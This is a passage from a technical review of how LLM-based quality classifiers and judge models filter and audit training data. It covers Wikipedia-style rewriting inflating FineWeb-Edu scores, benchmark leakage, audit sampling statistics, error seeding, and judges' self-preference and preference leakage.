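| CommonSenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |

FineWeb-Edu's gains are all in science and exam subjects, and the biggest are in school science, which is close to the prompt's criteria. Scores on the other five benchmarks fell slightly or barely changed. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, but Penedo and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they tested how well their models predicted different kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, and the FineWeb model was better on general web text and social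 media. The filter had increased the share of pages about education and history, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

None of this matters much if the developer wants a model that is good at school subjects. But the scores don't measure a page's overall quality. A clear and accurate guide to mortgages may score low because the subject isn't taught to ten-year-olds.

UltraFineWeb avoids most of the losses. Its classifier also uses fastText, and can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs. To choose the classifier's good examples, the team took an almost fully trained model, trained it on a last 10 billion tokens that included a candidate collection, and checked whether its results improved. Each trial took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. This is better than choosing examples on a hunch, but it means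 that test results determine which text the classifier learns to label as good.

### A cup of tea in encyclopedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether changing a page's style can change its score. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had the model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron.

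In one of the originals, someone enthuses about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored this text 0.52. The rewrite, which has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and explains that a user recently prepared one, scored 2.76, which rounds up to 3, a pass. By contrast, a description of a classroom activity on binary code, which already read like teaching material, scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after.

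Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. The researchers report in their abstract that rewriting would reverse FineWeb-Edu's decision on about 7% of documents, but their results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. Because FineWeb-Edu admits only about 9% of FineWeb's text, either figure for it means that rewriting everything would increase the amount admitted by more than half. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could deliberately use rewriting to get text into training sets.

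The prompt's rules reward clear, organised writing, so some of the rise is legitimate. The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites may also contain mistakes. Still, removing the word "I" from a tea review shouldn't make it count as school material.

The error could come from the small classifier or from the large model it imitates. The researchers had three master's students score each of 100 documents using the same prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so at least part of the error comes from the large model, and the small one has learned an inflated scale. The gap may be smaller on ordinary web pages, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most when rewritten. They also don't report Llama's scores for the rewritten versions, which would show how much of the bias toward encyclopedia style the small model added.

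The classifier probably added some errors of its own. A small classifier doesn't follow a page's argument, so it has to rely on whatever features of the text tend to go with high scores, and its imitation is far from exact. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier trained on Llama's ratings of low, medium and high quality. Of the 2,630 test documents that this classifier rated high, Llama had rated 73% high, 24% medium and 3% low. *GAPERON*'s classifier also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it could not detect problems after that point.

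### Unlike the web, rather than like the "good" set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that pages selected with the second recipe often don't resemble the good set. (An earlier version, posted in October 2025, was titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*.) They trained classifiers with several good sets, used each classifier to select the top-scoring part of a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the selections.

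As the cutoff got stricter, the models generally did better on ARC's easier questions. For every good set except one, they also got better at predicting the good set's text up to a point, and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the good set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web. If stricter filtering had kept making the selected pages more like the good set, these predictions should have kept improving.

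The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier would give a page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is how common such a page is in the good set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is how common it is on the web. Suppose plain explanations make up 20% of the good set and 10% of the web, while exam questions with worked answers make up 1% of the good set and 0.05% of the web. The explanations score 0.67 and the exam questions 0.95. A filter with a cutoff of 0.9 keeps the exam questions and throws out all the explanations, although explanations are twenty times as common in the good set.

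Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one good set into tenths according to the classifier's scores. As filtering got stricter, models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also more like the benchmark questions. So the classifier in effect filters the good set as well as the web, and this can help. In one experiment, the researchers made a new good set large enough to train on, used it to train a second classifier, and kept the 1% of the web corpus that this classifier scored highest. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new good set.

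The benchmark gains still don't show that the classifier recognises quality. The good set that raised ARC scores the most was ARC itself, which suggests that resemblance to the test matters a great deal. The researchers also tried a definition of quality that doesn't involve benchmarks. If one body of text is cleaner than another in a useful sense, a model trained on the clean text should do better on the messy text than a model trained on the messy text. This mostly held when they made text messy by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. They conclude that this kind of filtering should be regarded only as a way to match the benchmarks better.

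That conclusion is a little strong. Their test is demanding, since a model trained on tidy science lessons has no reason to do well on forum posts. They themselves recommend classifiers for removing bad data at scale. But a developer who reports only a higher ARC score hasn't ruled out their explanation.

### Test questions in a haystack

A filter that favours text resembling a benchmark may also favour the benchmark's own questions, many of which people have copied onto web pages. Godey and colleagues, who built the Gaperon family of French and English models at the French research institute Inria, tested this with 35 questions and their answers. Fifteen came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science). They added each question and its answer as a separate document to 99,965 documents from FineWeb, then ranked all 100,000 with four quality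 classifiers.

DCLM's classifier put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank test questions highly, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. It was trained on Llama's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and the rating prompt did not emphasise teaching or instructions. Godey and colleagues suggest that DCLM's classifier favours test questions because its positive training examples are full of short questions with direct answers and a little reasoning, much like benchmark items.

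If a filter keeps the top 5% of a corpus and that 5% includes every leaked test question, those questions become 20 times as common in the training data. At DCLM's actual cutoff of 10%, they become 10 times as common. The experiment used only 35 questions, and real leaks often appear on pages with a lot of other text, so the true increase could be smaller.

Something like this may have happened to the predecessors of Olmo 3. Godey and colleagues searched for the exact text of MMLU questions and found about 1% of them in the training data for OLMo 1 and 24% in the data for OLMo 2, which included DCLM-Baseline. One source was an educational website that had published many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with explanations. The researchers say the search was crude because it also counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two models' data may also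 have differed in ways unrelated to the classifier.

Leaked questions probably don't explain DCLM's high scores. Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they could find in DCLM-Baseline and trained a new model, which scored 52.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 51.8% from before the deletion. OLMo 2 scores 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions that appear in its training data than on the rest, but one of the Gaperon models, trained on a different mix of data, has exactly the same gap, so the leaked questions may simply be easier. Deleting leaked questions also leaves in place all the other pages laid out like exam questions, and a classifier that ranks real exam questions so highly presumably selects many of those pages.

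### Tests that suit the classifier

The large model, or whoever picks the good set, favours tidy explanatory text. The small classifier learns to favour the same kind of text, along with features that happen to accompany it, such as headings or a question-and-answer layout. Developers then test the classifier with exam questions, which have a similar layout and cover similar subjects. A classifier could therefore do well at every stage without being able to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one written in the same style.

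Sometimes the overlap between a classifier's training examples and the test benchmarks is explicit. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) included questions from two benchmarks, a multilingual MMLU and INCLUDE, in their classifier's set of good examples. They later tested the models trained on the filtered data on versions of both. For Spanish, filtering with their multilingual classifier raised the INCLUDE score from 34.9% to 38.9% and the MMLU score from 28.1% to 30.5%. It also raised the HellaSwag score from 50.1% to 53.1%. They don't list HellaSwag among their good examples, so the gain isn't confined to the benchmarks the classifier learned from.

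Turki and colleagues also trained a classifier on only Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by a classifier trained on French, and the model trained on the pages it selected did slightly better on average. The classifier may have learned something general about good writing, or it may have learned what an instruction or a Wikipedia page looks like, which changes little between languages. The researchers say they can't determine which.

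In Gaperon, by contrast, the classifier doesn't suit the benchmarks. Its models scored below most others of similar size on them, but when a language model judged their writing, the versions trained mostly on the filtered web text tended to score better. Godey and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the low benchmark scores, including choices in their training code that they could not test at full scale. A model that judges writing also has biases, which it may share with the model that labelled the data (see "How a critic comes to share the pipeline's errors").

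Anyone auditing such a filter should therefore find out which tests the developers used to choose the good set and the cutoff, and try at least one they did not use. It would also help to have people check a sample of accepted pages for factual accuracy, since neither recipe checks for this.

### Open data in 2026

Some open releases still depend on the 2024 classifiers. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that outsiders can audit it. About 80% of its roughly 450 billion tokens came from the web, and its general web text is DCLM-Baseline plus the FineWeb-Edu pages that score at least 3. The team added no quality classifier and left in near-duplicates across the two datasets, so a page that scores well on both classifiers can appear twice. Olmo 3's classifier is new but follows DCLM's recipe.

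The open project Marin uses quality scores to sort its training data, but low-quality text can stay in the mixture because much of the text a model receives in use is messy. The data come from 152 open datasets, though a handful of labs supplied most of the text (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). The team removes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which should catch most exact copies of test questions. They sort the rest into 40 topics and five bands of quality, giving 200 groups. To decide how often to sample each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. The grouping separates a page's topic from its quality, which FineWeb-Edu's single score does not, but the formula makes the whole mixture depend on benchmark performance.

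Some model developers now score several qualities of a document separately. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, for which fine-tuned versions of Qwen rate every web document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth and other qualities. Separate ratings are more useful than a single number because a developer can see why a page failed. The accuracy rating deserves the least trust, because a model that is given only the page can't look anything up and is likely to pass a well-organised page that repeats a common mistake.

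## Measuring what the critic misses

To find out how many bad items get past a critic, experts have to check a sample that includes items the critic accepted. Expert time is expensive and errors among accepted items are fairly rare, so many audits find only a handful of errors.

### Sampling both piles

An audit starts with a written definition of an error, because recall means little until the experts agree on what the critic should have caught. They need to decide, for example, whether an ambiguous question counts or only a false answer. They also need to decide whether to count individual mistakes or only recurring patterns. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) audited the judge model built into a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They recorded only recurring patterns of failure, so one-off mistakes did not count against the judge.

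The auditor then draws separate random samples of the flagged and accepted items, shuffles them together, and gives them to experts without the critic's verdicts. Suppose experts check 100 of the 1,050 flagged items in the 10,000-item example and 500 of the 8,950 accepted ones, and the error rate in each sample is close to the rate in the group it came from. The 95% intervals below come from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

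| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 1,050 | 8,950 |
| Items checked | 100 | 500 |
| Bad items found | 57 | 22 |
| Share bad (95% interval) | 57% (47–66%) | 4.4% (2.9–6.6%) |
| Bad items implied | about 599 | about 394 |

The error rate in the accepted sample, 4.4%, is the estimate of the residual error rate. To estimate recall, the auditor first scales each sample's error count up to its whole pile, which gives 599 / (599 + 394), or about 60%. Using the raw counts would give 57 / (57 + 22), or 72%, which overstates recall in the way described earlier.

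The 95% interval for recall runs from about 49% to 70%, which is wide for 600 expert judgements. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the accepted sample, which contains only 22 bad items. Taking 300 items from each pile would widen the interval to about 47% to 72%, so most of the experts' time should go to accepted items. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many labels.

As in the CriticGPT audit, the flagged examples alone don't determine the critic's recall, because about 599 caught errors would be equally consistent with a recall of 95% or 20%.

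Hiding the critic's verdicts keeps experts from following them, but experts still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing any of the judge's output. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person caught a real defect that the other missed. If experts overlook bad items in the accepted sample, the audit will understate the residual error rate and probably overstate recall. Paying a second expert to check each accepted item is therefore worthwhile where the budget allows.

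### A sample with no errors

Sometimes the experts find nothing wrong with the accepted sample. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ random items contain no errors is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably open:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a sample of 300 items with no errors still allows an error rate of about 1%, or 90 bad items among the 8,950. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors. In the chemistry audit described earlier, people found all 49 accepted records correct, which still allows an error rate of about 6%.

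The rule also applies to a critic that catches nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues confirmed 23 defects, and the chatbot's automatic gate had flagged none of the conversations. By the rule, the gate's recall could still be as high as 13%. The researchers had oversampled the long, complicated conversations that the gate handles worst, so the gate might do better on ordinary orders.

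The scoring form and the gate caused more of the misses than the judge model did. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three headings (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), so 113 of the 114 notes about the cart or the order confirmation ended up with a bad mark for "brand voice". The gate ignored these marks because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. An auditor relying on the judge's notes would have greatly overrated this system, so an audit should measure the verdict that decides whether an item stays in the dataset.

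### From the flag rate to the error rate

A developer who already knows a critic's recall and false-alarm rate can estimate the number of bad items in a new batch without having experts check any of it. As before, let $b$ be the share of bad items, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The critic flags a fraction $r$ of the bad items and a fraction $f$ of the good ones, so the share of items it flags, $p$, is

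$$p = rb + f(1-b)$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

In the 10,000-item example, this is (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true error rate. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to judge models and worked out an interval for the result. The squared standard error is approximately

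$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{b^2\,r(1-r)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + \frac{(1-b)^2 f(1-f)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of items the critic judged, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of bad and good items with gold labels that the developer used to measure $r$ and $f$. The first term shrinks to almost nothing when the critic judges thousands of items, but the other two depend on expert labels.

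If the developer used 100 bad items and 100 good ones, the estimate of 10% has an interval from about 3% to 17%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 90% of the items in the dataset are good. Lee and colleagues give a rule for splitting the labels between the two kinds. Under that rule, the developer would use about 50 bad items and 150 good ones, which narrows the interval only slightly, to between 4% and 16%.

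If experts ignored the critic and checked 200 random items, the interval would run from about 6% to 14%. Using the labels to correct this critic's flag rate is worse than not using the critic. Lee and colleagues found the same with all seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. On an easier benchmark, the judge GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone. Their formula implies that when 10% of items are bad, a critic needs about 93% recall and a 7% false-alarm rate to do as well as the labels alone.

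The correction is more attractive when the developer measures the critic's rates once and reuses them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a careful example, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 other pairs as similar. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty in both rates in their intervals. They state that the method assumes both rates stay the same across the whole set.

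### When the errors get harder

Lee and colleagues prove that the formula still works if a new batch has more or fewer bad items than the sample used to measure the critic, as long as the critic's chances of flagging a bad item and of flagging a good one stay the same. The formula may fail if the new batch has different kinds of errors, because the critic may be more or less likely to flag them.

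Suppose the developer measures 90% recall on errors that are easy to spot, but the critic's recall on the real errors is 60%. The correction then gives an error rate of (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 6.5%, when the true error rate is 10%. The estimate of what remains after filtering is much further off, because in a dataset of 10,000 items the developer would expect the critic to have missed about 65 bad items when it has missed 400.

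Recall can vary more than this between pipelines. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge checked synthetic data with planted errors. It caught 89% of the contradictions of source material when an 8-billion-parameter model had generated the data, but only 20% when the generator had 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who changed generators but kept the old recall figure could be wrong by a factor of four.

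*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make an estimate worse. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, with a difference $r - f$ of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by $r - f$, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the rates.

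Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's two rates and the difference between them, with intervals, and measuring them separately for each model it judges. For training data, measuring separately means collecting new gold labels whenever the generator, the prompt or the subject matter changes. If the figures look bad, he advises making a weaker claim rather than trying other formulas until one gives a better answer.

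The formula fails when a critic flags nothing, because $p$ is then zero and the estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. No correction of the gate's results could have recovered any of the 23 defects in Zhang and colleagues' batch.

### A few gold labels and many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by taking its gold labels from the dataset under audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientists who have a large number of machine predictions and a small number of real measurements. For an audit, the critic judges all $N$ items and experts judge a random $n$ of them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the critic flags item $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the experts find item $j$ bad. The estimated error rate is

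$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - c_j)$$

The first term is the critic's flag rate. The second is the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the critic's on the same items, and adding it removes the critic's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this adjustment the rectifier.

Suppose experts check 500 random items from the 10,000 and find 50 bad ones, while the critic has flagged 52 of the 500. The estimate is 10.5% + (10.0% − 10.4%), or 10.1%. Bias in the critic doesn't make the estimate wrong on average, and a poor critic only makes it less precise.

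The combined estimate may not be much more precise than one from the gold labels alone, though. The 500 gold labels give an error rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. Adding the critic's 10,000 verdicts in this way leaves the margin at about 2.6 points, because the critic's misses and false alarms add nearly as much noise as its verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) describes an improved method that gives the verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. In this example, the method gives them about half weight, which reduces the margin to about 2.2 points.

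Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the gold labels. No unbiased method that uses a random sample of gold labels and the critic's yes-or-no verdicts can make each gold label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

gold labels used alone. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.54, which gives a factor of 1.4. The 500 labels therefore do the work of about 700, however many items the critic judges.

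Dorner and colleagues then show that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. This is often true of critics of synthetic data, since developers often use models of similar strength to generate the data and to check it. A more accurate critic raises the limit to $2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the critic's error rate divided by the generator's. In the example, the critic is right on 91.5% of the items and the pipeline on 90%, so $\epsilon$ is 0.85 and the limit is about 2.4, well above the actual saving.

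A critic can agree closely with the gold labels without producing any saving. In the example, a critic that accepted every item would agree with the gold labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts would be useless. In tests on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The limit matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

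The critic's verdicts are even less help to an auditor who wants the residual error rate. Every accepted item got the same verdict, so the verdicts can't distinguish the bad items from the good ones. A critic that gives a numerical score may still help. Dorner and colleagues got larger savings by using a judge's probabilities instead of its final answers.

These methods can also be inaccurate when the critic is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly identified Gemma as more accurate, but it estimated the gap at about 15 points when the true gap was 4.8.

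### Sixty medical items

The MeditronFO audit shows how much a small sample can reveal. Before generating the final data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had four clinicians rewrite the prompts. The clinicians worried that an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments might rule out care that poorer health systems still depend on. The table below takes the 60-item check described earlier and breaks it down by type of fault, with 95% intervals for each judge's recall calculated from the published counts.

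| Fault | Marked by the clinician | Found by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Found by Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 (19–81%) | 3 (19–81%) |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 (5–70%) | 1 (5–70%) |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 (15–85%) | 2 (15–85%) |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 (24–76%) | 3 (11–60%) |
| Item rejected | 10 | 9 (60–98%) | 8 (49–94%) |

A judge that catches 3 of 6 factual errors may have a true recall of 20% or 80%. The counts make it unlikely that either judge finds nearly all factual errors, but they are too small to show which judge is better or whether hallucinations are harder to catch than factual errors. Measuring a recall of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 known errors. At the clinician's rate of one factual error in ten items, someone would have to check nearly 1,000 items to find that many.

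The judges did better at judging whole items than at finding particular faults. A judge can miss an item's factual error and still reject the item for another reason, such as an unclear question. This is enough for a filter that deletes whole items, but not for a pipeline that uses the judge's comments to repair them.

After the clinician's review, the team regenerated answers that had been cut off and added the gate described earlier, in which a model has to match the answer key. Most of the questions the gate dropped probably had a real problem. In the set expanded from public exam questions, the model missed the key on 7.7% of questions, and on 6.3% it chose the same alternative every time, which suggests a wrong key or a misleading question more than a hard one. Neither change catches a false claim when the model makes the same error.

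The judges' flag rates on the final corpus, 12.2% and 9.7%, come from 200 items in each of its four parts. The correction formula appears to offer a way to turn these figures into an error rate. On the clinician's 60 items, Gemini caught 90% of the rejects and flagged 34% of the accepted items, so the formula gives

$$\frac{0.122 - 0.34}{0.90 - 0.34} \approx -0.39$$

An error rate of minus 39% is impossible, as is the minus 21% from Gemma's figures. Chance in the sample of 50 accepted items probably doesn't explain these results, since even the low ends of the intervals for the two false-alarm rates, about 22% and 13%, are above the flag rates on the final corpus. The judges must have treated the 60 items differently from the final corpus. One reason is that the 60 items were all synthetic, while more than a third of the final corpus comes from established medical question sets. The judges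 flagged fewer factual errors in those sets (5.0% and 6.5%) than in questions generated from clinical guidelines (14.0% and 13.1%).

The judges also disagreed with each other on some parts of the corpus. Gemini flagged factual errors in 26% of the synthetic patient cases, and Gemma in 8%. Without a clinician's verdicts on those cases, nobody can tell which rate is closer to the truth. Unlike most developers, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published enough detail to reveal these problems. The most useful addition would be a clinician's review of a few hundred accepted items from the final corpus.

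### Planting errors to see what the critic finds

An auditor can plant errors in the data instead of searching for rare ones. If the critic flags 60 of 100 planted errors, its estimated recall on errors of that kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%. If it flags 600 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 57% to 63%. Neither estimate requires an expert to read the examples the critic accepted.

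Software engineers have used this idea for decades under the name error seeding. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, credit the method to Mills and show how to put correct confidence limits on its results. The tester inserts known errors into a program at random and looks for errors of both kinds. If testing finds $s$ of $S$ planted errors and $k$ natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is

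$$k \times \frac{S}{s}$$

The teaching page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 original ones. At that detection rate, the program should have had about 300 original errors, so about 81 are left to find. The 27 undiscovered planted errors are also still in the program. Someone auditing training data therefore needs a record of every planted error so they can remove them all before training.

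The estimate depends on planted errors being as easy to find as natural ones. In software, planted errors are usually small edits, such as one variable name swapped for another, while the natural errors that survive late testing do so because they are hard to find. Planting more errors doesn't fix this mismatch, because 1,000 planted errors that are too easy to find still give an auditor a narrow interval around the wrong recall.

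Planted errors can be harder or easier to catch than real ones. The bugs planted for CriticGPT, for example, were harder to spot than natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognise and correct planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku. The models did far better on these than on their own errors, with a gap of over 40 percentage points for Gemma and Llama models. The paper tested self-correction after training rather than a separate critic, but the same gap could easily appear in an audit. A critic's recall on planted errors can therefore be higher or lower than its recall on real ones.

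A critic's measured recall depends on which kinds of error the test set contains. The judges in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* caught 82% to 90% of contradictions of the source when the generators had 4 or 8 billion parameters, but only 28% to 42% of faulty instructions from the same generators. A test set made up mostly of contradictions would make either judge's overall score misleadingly high. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models have more trouble noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact. Asking the models specifically about omissions helped, but it also produced more false alarms. Auditors should report recall separately for each kind of error and, if they know how often the pipeline makes each kind, weight the results accordingly.

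The way the critic's answers are scored can also change the result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors, five in each document. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the errors using line numbers, shared keywords and the type of error. A finding with the right line number counted as a detection even if it misdescribed the problem, which can inflate recall. A finding that correctly identified an error present before the planted ones were added counted as a false alarm, which makes a good critic look worse, especially in documents that already had many faults.

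Planted errors can still show that a critic is weak. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system listed 27% of these errors among the paper's weaknesses, and one built on a much larger model listed 21%. The best system noted some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of its final review, like the unused bug notes in the coffee chatbot. A developer can also rerun the same planted set after every change to a critic to see whether its recall has dropped. To measure recall on real errors, the developer still needs a sample of accepted items.

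In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the model that had generated the documents also planted the errors, an inexpensive method that many developers will be tempted to copy. However, a model can plant only errors that it can identify as errors. If it has learned an outdated drug dose as correct, it will write that dose into the data as fact and never include it in the test.

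## How a critic comes to share the pipeline's errors

A critic built on the model that learned the outdated dose will probably accept it. A critic can share the pipeline's errors whenever both depend on the same model, labels, instructions or data. This dependence is obvious when one model both produces and checks the data, but auditors may not know about it when a third model wrote training data for both the critic and the pipeline.

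### One model in both roles

Developers often have one model generate data and then check it in a fresh session. The new session doesn't change what the model has learned, so the model may misread a question the same way when checking as when answering.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this by having each of six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets and then judge its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Medical images are a hard case, and on general images this share was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for five of the models.

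Those figures could just mean that the models accept almost anything. To check, the researchers had each of the six models judge known wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepted half of comparable mistakes from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

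Even when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

An auditor can copy Jin and colleagues' hidden-source test. The test requires known wrong items from the pipeline's model and from several other models, plus at least one outside critic for comparison. If the pipeline's critic misses far more of the pipeline's errors than of the other models' errors, and the outside critic doesn't, the pipeline's critic has probably inherited a blind spot.

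A related problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over another model's. Some of this preference is justified because the judge's own answer is sometimes better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems with checkable answers to separate justified preference from the rest. When only one of two answers to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

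Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem will also struggle to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. By their slightly different measure, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on maths problems fell from 54% to 20%, though there were only 20 wrong answers to test. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control the benefit was inconsistent.

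Jin and colleagues' result is closer to what happens in a data filter, where the critic is usually given one item at a time and no better answer to compare it with. If the critic accepts a bad item because it is biased toward its own output, switching to an unrelated critic of similar ability should help. If it accepts the item because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error, a more knowledgeable critic is needed.

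### Preference leakage

A critic can also be related to the pipeline through training. A model trained on another's output picks up habits of style and content along with the facts, and may pass those habits on to a third model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that wrote a student model's training data is related to the judge that grades the student. They define three kinds of relation: the generator and the judge are the same model, one inherits from the other through training, or both belong to the same model family.

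In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to train a separate copy of each of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, so that the students would not already have learned from other models' answers. The students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and the three models that wrote the training answers judged which student's answers were better.

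To measure the inflation, Li and colleagues take two judges, A and B, and the student trained on each one's answers. Write $W_{AB}$ for the share of comparisons that student A wins according to judge B, and $\bar{W}_A$ for the average of $W_{AA}$ and $W_{AB}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{AA}-\bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right]$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. It is zero if the two judges agree.

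With Mistral students, the score averaged 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%). Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their near-zero scores, because the measure can't detect a preference that both judges share.

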